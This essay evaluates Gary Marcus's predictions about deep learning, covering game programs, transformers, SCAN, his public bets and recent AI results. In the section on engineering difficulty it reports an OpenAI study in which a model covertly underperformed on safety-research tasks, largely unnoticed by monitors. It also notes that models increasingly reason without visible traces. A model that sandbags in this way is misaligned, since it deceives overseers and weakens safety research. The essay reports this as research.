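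In 2018 Marcus predicted that a system for both board games and Atari would probably need a broader set of innate machinery than either of DeepMind's existing programs. MuZero later played both. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games. Marcus was right about the Atari program, which lacked MuZero's tree search. He was mostly wrong about AlphaZero, because MuZero needed less knowledge of each game and only small additions to handle Atari's scoring.

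MuZero's programmers kept tree search and convolution, and they still told the system which moves were legal in the actual position on the board. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it without search on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This result is a better argument for built-in search than any Marcus had in 2018, and it comes from a type of game in which he had thought search was "of little value".

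Marcus doubts that MuZero's learned numbers amount to a real model of the game, because such systems transfer poorly to new circumstances. He cited a Breakout experiment in which moving the paddle up a few pixels made a program play much worse. But that experiment tested programs that learn without a model, so it doesn't show how MuZero would have done.

#### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built a chess program that does not search through future moves. It is a transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, with 270 million parameters and no convolution. It reads the position as a line of text, estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and plays the move with the highest estimate. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, but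 only 2,299 against other programs.

In a tournament between programs, the ratings were as follows (they are not comparable with the ratings against people):

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative of AlphaZero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per legal move | – | 2,711 |

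Search added more than 400 points to both AlphaZero and Leela. The transformer's strength without search also came from search indirectly, because it was trained on 15.3 billion judgments that Stockfish made by searching. Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to make them on a single processor. The network had learned to approximate the results of a search rather than memorizing the answers, since almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in its training data. Tree search is thus unnecessary for playing chess very well, but the experiment still relied on it for training.

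A chess network without search is also less reliable in strange positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network after removing from the training data every position with more pieces of a type than a player starts with, such as three white queens. The network had no list of legal moves. It made a legal move in all ordinary test positions and in 97.2 percent of those with extra pieces. Even on artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights, the figure was 90.2 percent.

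The quality of its moves fell much further. It chose the move Stockfish ranked best in 56 percent of ordinary positions, 30 percent of those with extra pieces, and 2 percent of the boards full of knights. Part of the drop may come from positions with many good moves, where a sensible player can easily choose a different one from Stockfish. But the network was also weaker than programs with explicit search at Chess960, a form of chess in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Although no one built in the rules of chess, the network seems to have learned them in a fairly general form, and its strategy in a less general one. A search procedure avoids this problem because it works out the consequences of a move in the same way whatever the position.

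#### Images and proteins

Removing convolution from image recognition is a good test of how much must be built in, because convolution had the strongest record of any built-in structure in deep learning. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours and how they relate.

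*Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) reports that the Vision Transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of the same size when it trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million pictures. When it first trained on much larger collections, it matched or beat the best existing systems on several tests. Its designers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias" (the assumptions a network starts with).

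LeCun had predicted this, including the need for more training. The Vision Transformer's designers removed convolution's assumption that nearby parts of a picture belong together, but they kept the assumption that the same operations apply everywhere. The model processes every patch with the same weights, so what it learns about the contents of one patch applies to all the others. The same weight sharing solved the even-number problem.

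DeepMind's programs for predicting the shapes of proteins went through a similar change. The designers of AlphaFold 2 (2021) built in the fact that a protein keeps its shape when it turns or moves. For AlphaFold 3 (2024) they dropped this constraint from the part that produces the final shape, because they could teach it by training the network on randomly turned and shifted copies of each molecule. They kept other specialised machinery, including a component that reasons about triangles of molecular building blocks, and the program still looks up related proteins in databases.

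### What structure saves

In several of these cases, large amounts of experience replaced built-in structure. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to learn chess. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 219,000. A version of MuZero designed to need less experience still trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game, or about 39 days of continuous play. With enough computing time, a program can generate as much experience of a game as it needs. A robot that breaks real dishes while learning to handle them can't generate experience this way.

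Recent work suggests that combining the two approaches can greatly reduce the amount of training data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who trained at MIT, described to *Nature* a system that answers questions about pictures, such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. A neural network recognises the objects, and a symbolic program works out the relations between them. Mao said that a purely neural system needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, while hers needs 70,000 and reaches 92 percent with only 7,000.

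These figures support Manning's view that structure lets a system learn more from less data. But the task suits symbols unusually well, because the pictures contain distinct objects with a few simple properties. Somebody also had to design a symbolic program for questions of this kind. And the figures don't show how many examples a network would need if it had already learned about objects and space from other data.

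Manning made the related complaint that plentiful data had let researchers succeed with inefficient systems and discouraged them from building ones that learn well. If he is right, the success of large networks shows that researchers with enough data can do without some built-in structure, but not that such structure has no value.

### Is evolution a kind of learning?

Empiricists respond to the evidence from newborn animals by arguing that evolution is itself a form of learning that takes place over millions of years. On this view, what looks innate in a chick is something its ancestors learned, and a machine could in principle learn the same things from enough experience.

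Marcus calls this one of the weakest replies he has heard. If "learning" covers any change over time, he argues, then rock formations are also a product of learning, and the word no longer distinguishes Locke's view from Plato's. In his view, evolution builds machinery that contains prior knowledge. A chick has that machinery before it has any experience.

Marcus is right about the chick, but there is a better version of the reply. A capable learner may need a lot of prior structure, but human designers don't have to supply it, because an automatic process could find it, as natural selection did. Sutton's proposal to build in only methods of discovery is compatible with this, and so is much of current practice, in which engineers first train a large network on general data so that it needs few examples to learn a particular task. What the network already has when it starts the new task works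 like innate knowledge and belongs under k in Marcus's formula, but relative to the start of training it belongs under e, because it all came from data.

The formula gives different answers because it doesn't fix when learning starts. For an animal, birth or conception is a natural starting point, but for a machine the choice is partly arbitrary. Marcus's argument that AI needs rich prior structure could therefore be correct even if his advice to build it in by hand is wrong. He has moved some way towards accepting this. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, his reply in Noema to a 2022 essay by LeCun and Jacob Browning, he writes that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid", distinguishing how a system arises from how it works once it exists.

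## What did Marcus's 2018 critique predict, and what has happened since?

The arguments about copying and innateness mostly concerned small networks and game-playing programs. On 2 January 2018 Marcus widened the attack to the whole field in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which lists ten concerns:

1. Deep learning needs too much data.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers poorly to new situations.
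3. It has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure, such as clauses inside sentences.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference.
5. It is not transparent enough.
6. It makes little use of prior knowledge.
7. It cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation.
8. It presumes a largely stable world.
9. It works well as an approximation, but people often cannot fully trust its answers.
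10. It is difficult to engineer with.

Every heading in the paper's list of ten problems except the eighth contains the words "thus far". The headings describe the technology of 2017, so later progress can make them out of date without showing that Marcus was wrong at the time. Marcus made his predictions in the text around the list. He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and that it "must be supplemented by other techniques" if AI was to reach general intelligence. He traced many of the ten problems to one cause, the failure to generalize outside the training space that he had found in his copying experiments. He also warned that disappointed investors might bring on another "AI winter", a collapse in funding like that of the 1970s, but no such collapse has happened.

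### First reactions

Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) collects the early replies. Thomas Dietterich, a former chair of the main machine-learning conference, called the article disappointing in a series of tweets. He objected that networks learn representations as well as mappings from inputs to outputs. A translation network, for instance, represents a sentence in memory and then generates the translation, and such networks had translated better than any symbolic system. He described deep learning as a new style of programming with its own reusable parts, such as convolution and memory units. According to TNW's *That’s not how any of this works*, he complained that Marcus "barely addresses the accomplishments of deep learning".

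LeCun wrote that Dietterich was "exactly right". He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and said that Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

The point about labels mattered because predicting text needs no human labels. LLMs are trained this way, and they made several of the ten concerns outdated. Marcus had discussed learning without labels, including LeCun's idea of training networks to predict the next frame of a video. He thought it useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". That forecast was wrong about inference but has held up much better on interpretability and debuggability.

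LeCun had dismissed the paper as "mostly wrong". Marcus later defended it in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022), giving seven examples of LeCun now saying what Marcus had said in 2018. One was an interview with LeCun, headlined with the claim that today's approaches would never lead to true intelligence. The two men had come closer to agreeing on what was wrong, but they still disagreed about how to fix it. LeCun's change of mind doesn't by itself show that either of them was right.

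### Data, transfer and structure

Marcus illustrated the first concern with an invented word. A "schmister" is a sister over 10 but under 21, and anyone who hears this can work out at once whether they have one. The networks of 2017 had no way to learn a concept from a definition. LLMs can learn one from a definition typed into a chat, without any change to their weights. But the training that makes this possible uses far more text than anyone could read. Marcus (2020) calculated in *The Next Decade in AI* that Google's chatbot Meena trained on the equivalent of about 341,000 books. The concern therefore still applies to training, but not to learning a new concept afterwards.

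Marcus's best evidence on transfer came from Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who tested networks that answered questions by marking words in a paragraph. One network correctly identified John Elway as a winning Super Bowl quarterback, but failed after Jia and Liang added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in a fictional "Champ Bowl". Across sixteen networks, such sentences cut average accuracy from 75 to 36 percent.

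Today's models can transfer skills between fields in a way that the networks Marcus criticised in 2018 could not. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually done by specialised biology models. About 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, though specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. It is harder to say whether the learning is still "shallow", because Marcus gave no measure of depth.

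For his third concern, about hierarchical structure, Marcus relied on Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who found in 2017 that recurrent networks "fail spectacularly" at tasks that require combining familiar parts systematically. Long proofs are a hard test of hierarchical structure, since each step may rest on a lemma that has its own proof. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. OpenAI's came with a proof that the proof assistant Lean had checked (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). These results show that networks can produce deeply nested structures correctly, but not that they represent those structures internally as trees, as Marcus thought they would need to.

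### Inference, knowledge and causes

Marcus's fourth concern was that no deep-learning system could draw conclusions a text doesn't state. He wrote that none could make open-ended inferences from real-world knowledge with anything like human accuracy. A reader has to distinguish "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary", for example, to work out who is leaving whom.

Medical diagnosis is a demanding test because doctors must decide what to ask as well as interpret the answers. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency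 cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. Simulated patients are easier to deal with than real ones, but Marcus's description no longer fits the technology.

Marcus's sixth concern has held up least well. He complained that researchers deliberately kept prior knowledge out of their systems, so that a network learning how towers of blocks fall had no access to Newton's laws. Common sense seemed even harder to include. He asked "Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt?" and knew of nobody who had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. He wrote "No training set will tell us that" about how to free a rope from bicycle spokes. Ordinary text turned out to contain much of this knowledge, and LLMs learn it in training. However, they store it in their weights, while Marcus wanted explicit statements such as "all men are mortal".

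Marcus's seventh claim, that deep learning so far cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation, is difficult to test because of the word "inherently". His example is that taller children know more words. Children gain both height and vocabulary as they grow up, so teaching a child new words won't make the child taller. An LLM can explain this, but it has read many explanations of cause and effect, so we can't tell from a correct answer whether anything in the network represents causes. A better test would be to have a system predict the results of new interventions, but Marcus didn't specify such a test.

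Marcus's eighth concern was that deep learning would suit Go, whose rules never change, better than politics or economics. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, had missed the peak of the 2013 season. Forecasting contests test this concern because nobody knows the answers when forecasters submit their predictions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas in spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. Forecasting bots can look up recent news, so a network with fixed weights can still be part of a system that keeps up with events.

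### Opacity and reliability

Three of Marcus's concerns have held up well, and they are related because people need some understanding of a system to trust or repair it. One of them, the fifth in his critique, was that a network's parameters have no labels that a person can read, unlike the variables in an ordinary program. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which weakens the partial remedy that models seemed to offer by writing out their reasoning.

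Marcus's evidence for the ninth concern included a 3D-printed turtle that a network classified as a rifle, and lightly defaced stop signs that networks misread as speed limit signs. Today's models still make many mistakes, though different ones. The coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 grades AI-written changes to software by whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic (2026) reports a best score of 49.1 percent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which means a maintainer would still reject about half of the changes.

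Under the tenth heading, Marcus quoted the title of a Google paper that called machine learning "the high-interest credit card of technical debt". Engineers can quickly build something that works in a limited setting, but this creates more work later when conditions change. He also cited Google's Peter Norvig on how much harder networks are to debug than ordinary programs.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a recent example. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items in coding tasks that looked like AI capabilities research, but only about 10 percent in matched tasks that looked like safety research. The company's monitors mostly missed the difference, and its researchers did not find the exact cause. Still, Marcus's phrase "difficult to engineer with" does not specify how difficult, and more than a billion people now use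 products that engineers have built on these networks.

### Frogs and dry cleaning

After the 2018 paper, Marcus began to publish specific questions that language models got wrong. In *The Next Decade in AI* he gave GPT-2 the prompt "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join." GPT-2 put the number of frogs at seventeen, and in another example it placed clothes left at the dry cleaner's "at my mom's house". Marcus noted that both answers were of the right kind, a number and a place. He blamed the errors on GPT-2's lack of any representation of individual things as they change over time. He wrote that systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2".

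In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of Locke's idea that the mind begins as a blank slate, because the model had enormous amounts of data and little innate structure. He judged that the idea had so far failed.

GPT-3 came out later that year with about a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI refused to give Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis access, so a colleague ran the 157 tests that Marcus and Davis list in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. In the best-known failure, the prompt described someone absent-mindedly adding a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

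In *My Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that Marcus repeatedly finds simple tasks that a model fails, a larger model soon does them, and Marcus then finds slightly harder ones. In 2022 Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. On prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, he gave it 4.5 out of six. It correctly said where the dry cleaning was and did not say that the juice drinker died. When GPT-4 appeared, another blogger reported in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* that it solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed.

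Marcus answered that the question had always been whether a model fails on a type of problem, not on one exact string of words. That is a reasonable standard, and Alexander had partly met it by trying a similar example alongside each of Marcus's prompts. Pinker sided with Marcus in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters …*. He doubted that each larger model would avoid the mistakes of the last one, because huge training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model.

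The reruns count against Marcus's explanation more than against his observations. If GPT-2 failed because networks of its kind cannot keep track of things, larger networks of the same kind should have kept failing. Instead, they either learned to keep track of things or found a way to answer without doing so. Alexander wrote in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the GPT models had shown neither that statistical AI can do everything the brain does nor that it can't.

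### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus's most notorious prediction is the title of an essay he published in March 2022, Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). His target was the hope that larger networks would be enough. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls steadily as the network grows:

L = (c/N)^0.076

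Prediction error shrinks by about 16 percent each time the number of parameters grows tenfold, as long as there is enough data and training time.

Marcus objected that L measures how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that the formula describes a trend that might stop, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He saw signs that the trend was already weakening: DeepMind had found that increasing a model's size helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and Google had found that larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

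He also cited a 2021 competition in NetHack, a video game that generates a new dungeon every time someone plays. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries 3 to 1. Marcus suspected that the networks lost because they could not rely on similar situations from their training.

Critics took the essay's title to mean that progress was about to stop, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked it a month later. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus replied that the essay was about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not overcome them. He conceded only that he would soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all. He gave the same account in an interview with Communications of the ACM.

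The essay mostly supports him, since it mainly argues for hybrids and does not predict that progress will end. But Marcus also wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and the field has since advanced faster than at any other time in its history. His main claim, that deep learning alone is the wrong tool for general intelligence, remains open because some of the improvement may come from the tools now used with the networks.

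His 2024 review also shows how hard it is to grade one's own predictions. He judged almost every statement in the essay "still true", including some that nobody could check, such as the claim that machines were a long way from genuinely understanding language. He wrote that driverless cars had seen no commercial rollout, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. He also said that no reliable system could give medical advice, a claim that the 2026 diagnosis results make much harder to defend.

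### A fox wearing lipstick

Alexander backed his view with money, though not against Marcus. In June 2022 he bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to put the parts of a scene together correctly within three years. There were five prompts, including "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". A generator had ten attempts at each, and Alexander would win if at least one picture was right in every detail for three of the five. He recorded the results in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten:

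| Date | Image generator | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander's own count) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Alexander had declared victory in September 2022, but evaluators at the data company Surge AI disagreed, and he withdrew the claim. In June 2025 the agreed judge, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, confirmed that Alexander had won.

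In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but called the wager "a stupid bet". He argued that companies could have trained on the prompts, which had been public for three years, and that success on five prompts doesn't show a general ability. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Marcus reports in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 failed all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut in the same month.

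His worry about training on the test is realistic. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, reports that OpenAI gave up on that coding benchmark partly because models had seen some of its problems in training. But training on the test can't explain all the results here, because Marcus himself found that GPT-4o could draw a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it, which was not one of the five prompts.

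GPT-4o still failed when Alexander combined the fox, the lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a headline, and a raven with a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once. His idea is plausible because small error rates add up over many details. If a generator gets each detail right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four details right 81 percent of the time, but all fifteen only 46 percent of the time. On this view, the remaining errors are a matter of degree. Marcus can reply that a system with a general method for combining parts shouldn't deteriorate in this way, and that people can go back and check a drawing against its description.

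He blamed such failures on "limitations inherent in LLMs" and predicted that people would still easily find failures of this kind at the end of 2027. This is one of his more testable forecasts, and its deadline is a year away.

### The offers to Elon Musk

In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that it would not. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*, set out the terms, which Marcus had drawn up with Davis. A system would have to do at least three of five things:

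- watch films and explain the characters' conflicts and motives
- do the same for novels
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and others raised the pool to $500,000. Musk had not replied when Wadhwa and Marcus published the terms, so this was only an offer.

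Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus disputed this, and an investor offered to raise the stake on a bet to $10 million. Marcus asked Musk whether he would accept in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*. Marcus was right about the forecast. Even the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress, gave AI only a 35 to 65 percent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

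### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published their terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

1. follow a new film, and summarise it without inventing anything
2. reliably answer questions about new novels
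3. write obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality without hallucinations
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
7. write Pulitzer-caliber books
8. write Oscar-caliber screenplays
9. make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
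10. convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. A panel of judges decides whether AI could do a task with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. If so, the task counts, even if nobody has tried it.

If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. An ordinary bet at these odds would be worthwhile for Brundage only if he were at least 91 percent sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). But both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charity.

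Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of the books, screenplays and discoveries. In 2024 that looked like a great advantage for Marcus, but it now looks smaller. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic (2026) says that it has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and that one of its models found the core algorithm without human input. The judges would have to decide whether a mathematical result counts as a scientific discovery of Nobel caliber. If they accepted it but rejected the books and screenplays, Brundage would still need all seven of the other tasks.

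Several of those tasks depend on reliability. The tenth requires success on 20 papers out of 20 from different areas of mathematics, which is stricter than producing one checked proof. The sixth requires bug-free code, and a score of 49.1 percent on FrontierCode does not suggest that models can do this yet, although the two tests measure different things. The bet remains open, and an early forecast in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage?* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning.

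### What machines can check

In 2018 Marcus argued that deep learning was suited to closed-ended classification, in which a network assigns each input to one of a limited number of categories. He expected it to struggle wherever the range of inputs and outputs was unlimited. Mathematics is one such field, since there is no limit to the number of possible proofs. Yet the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field, was proved with AI in November 2026. In early December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, with a main result proved in Lean. Models also often finish software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

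The evidence better fits a boundary between verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. Such a gap might open because, when a program can check an answer, a model can make thousands of attempts and training can reinforce the successful ones. Nobody has a comparable checker for a wise decision or a good novel. Diagnosis and forecasting also count as verifiable, because somebody eventually finds out the right answer.

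Models from the same generation as those that settled famous open problems have done poorly at judging research ideas. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. In a rerun that November, two newer models scored close to chance and a third scored below it.

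Marcus was therefore right that deep learning would do better at some kinds of task than others, but he misjudged which kinds. He has since focused more on economics. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) repeats that LLMs are unreliable and cites studies that found little return on companies' AI spending. He accepts that the models may be improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars investors are putting in. Neither a boom nor a slump in investment would show whether neural networks need symbols.

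## Can a neural network learn to manipulate symbols on its own?

Neural networks now do many things that Marcus thought would need symbols. Either those tasks never needed symbol manipulation, or training has taught networks to do it. The second explanation would support Marcus's claim that robust AI needs symbols but count against his claim that some of the machinery for manipulating them must be innate.

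### Browning and LeCun's case for learning

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), Browning and LeCun made the best-known argument that a neural network can learn to manipulate symbols on its own. They accept that human-like AI must manipulate symbols but deny that engineers have to build this ability in as a separate module.

One of their reasons is that backpropagation depends on how small changes affect the output. Suppose a network passes a number to a conventional program, which applies one rule if the number is above 0.5 and another if it isn't. Moving the number from 0.62 to 0.63 changes nothing in the program's output, so backpropagation can't determine which way to adjust the weights. Browning and LeCun conclude that such "non-differentiable" modules are incompatible with deep learning. That conclusion goes too far, because AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the moves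 its tree search had chosen, without sending corrections back through the search.

They also argue that a symbolic module would force all reasoning through a bottleneck. Researchers in symbolic AI failed to write rules for an ambiguous world, and hybrids, tried since the 1980s, have often done worse than plain networks.

Their deeper reason is that they see human symbols, such as words, maps and rituals, as inventions that our ancestors developed over the last two million years to coordinate with one another. On this view, children learn to use these symbols, and the reasoning people do in their heads derives from that public practice. If people learn symbols by watching others use them, a network with enough examples might do the same.

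Browning and LeCun think that symbolic ability comes in degrees. When they asked the image generator DALL-E for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle, or put the harness on the squirrel. They expect better networks to overcome such errors, as networks have overcome earlier problems. But they don't expect scaling alone to produce human-like intelligence.

### Marcus's three classes of system

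Marcus replied in Noema that a hybrid remains a hybrid even if it learned its symbols. He also denied having said that a system without symbols at the start could never acquire them. In 2001 he had called it unlikely that people learn symbol manipulation, but not impossible. He divided systems into three classes:

1. systems that come with the full apparatus of symbol manipulation, such as programming languages
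2. systems that start without it but can acquire it, given the right data and training
3. systems that can't acquire all of it even with adequate training

He put the deep learning of 2022 in the third class, with some caveats. His evidence included Google's Minerva, a language model for mathematics that still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

Marcus argued that either symbol manipulation is innate, or something else, not yet discovered, is innate and makes symbol manipulation possible to learn. This seems hard to dispute, because every learner has to start with something. The boundary between the second and third classes is easier to test, because researchers can train ordinary networks and see what they learn.

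He also accused LeCun of changing his position without admitting it. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had called for operations on large vectors (lists of numbers) to replace rules that manipulate symbols. According to Marcus, LeCun's only response to the Noema article was to retweet a vague reply by Browning.

LeCun, who now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, explains his current view in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He thinks an intelligent machine must search for solutions and check them, an idea he credits to classical AI. He says a pure language model doesn't search, and one that writes many answers and picks the best searches only in a primitive way.

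However, LeCun wants this search to take place in an "abstract continuous representation space" rather than in language. His proposed system learns a description of the world that leaves out whatever it can't predict, much as the gas law PV = nRT ignores the positions of individual molecules. It plans by searching for a series of actions that its model predicts will lead to the goal. LeCun has adopted search from the symbolic tradition but wants to avoid explicit symbols. He and Marcus agree that language models alone are not enough.

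### "Jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematic thought into an experiment. They invented SCAN, a language of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and trained recurrent networks to translate each command into a series of actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
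| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

They tried 180 network designs and four ways of dividing the commands between training and testing. The best design for each test scored as follows:

| Commands in the test | Best average score |
|---|---|
| a random 20 percent | 99.8% |
| those that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| combinations with "turn left", which training showed only alone | 90.3% |
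| combinations with "jump", which training showed only alone | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks had learned "jump", "walk" and "walk twice", but they couldn't carry out "jump twice". "Turn left" was much easier because its action, LTURN, also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it in many combinations. The network's internal codes also gave no basis for treating "jump" as the same kind of word as "run". On a scale where 1 means that two codes point in the same direction, the similarity between "run" and "look" was 0.73, but the highest similarity between "jump" and any other command was 0.15.

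Oddly, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left". Performance improved gradually with more examples. Training on 32 different "jump" combinations raised the score on the others to 88.4 percent, but someone who had grasped the rule would not need that many.

These results are a problem for connectionists, but Marcus's 1998 proof about untrained units doesn't explain them, since every word in "jump twice" had occurred in training. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) found that SCAN doesn't always capture the kind of generalization it was designed to measure. The paper proposed translating actions back into commands, and models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reverse task.

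### Practice at learning new words

Six years later, the same two researchers reported a network that could handle "jump". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used meta-learning, which means training a system on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning.

They first tested people on an invented language. In one version "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the previous colour three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Blicket" alternates two colours, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green. The 25 participants saw 14 examples and then had to interpret ten new phrases.

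The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and no symbolic module. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 problems of this kind, each with its own randomly generated grammar. For the test, they froze its weights and gave it the same 14 examples as the people, in a language that was not in its training data.

People gave the correct answer 80.7 percent of the time, and the network 82.4 percent. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5 percent and the network 77.8 percent. The network's figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs, and it sampled its answers at random according to the probabilities it gave them. When that network always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes. It matched people closely partly because Lake and Baroni had mixed human-like errors into its training at about the rate people make them.

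On SCAN's "jump" test, meta-learning cut the error rate from 99.27 percent to 0.22 percent. Lake and Baroni kept reassigning the meanings of the words during training, so the network had to work out from examples what each word currently meant. This practice taught the network that words of one type are interchangeable, an assumption a symbolic system would have had from the start.

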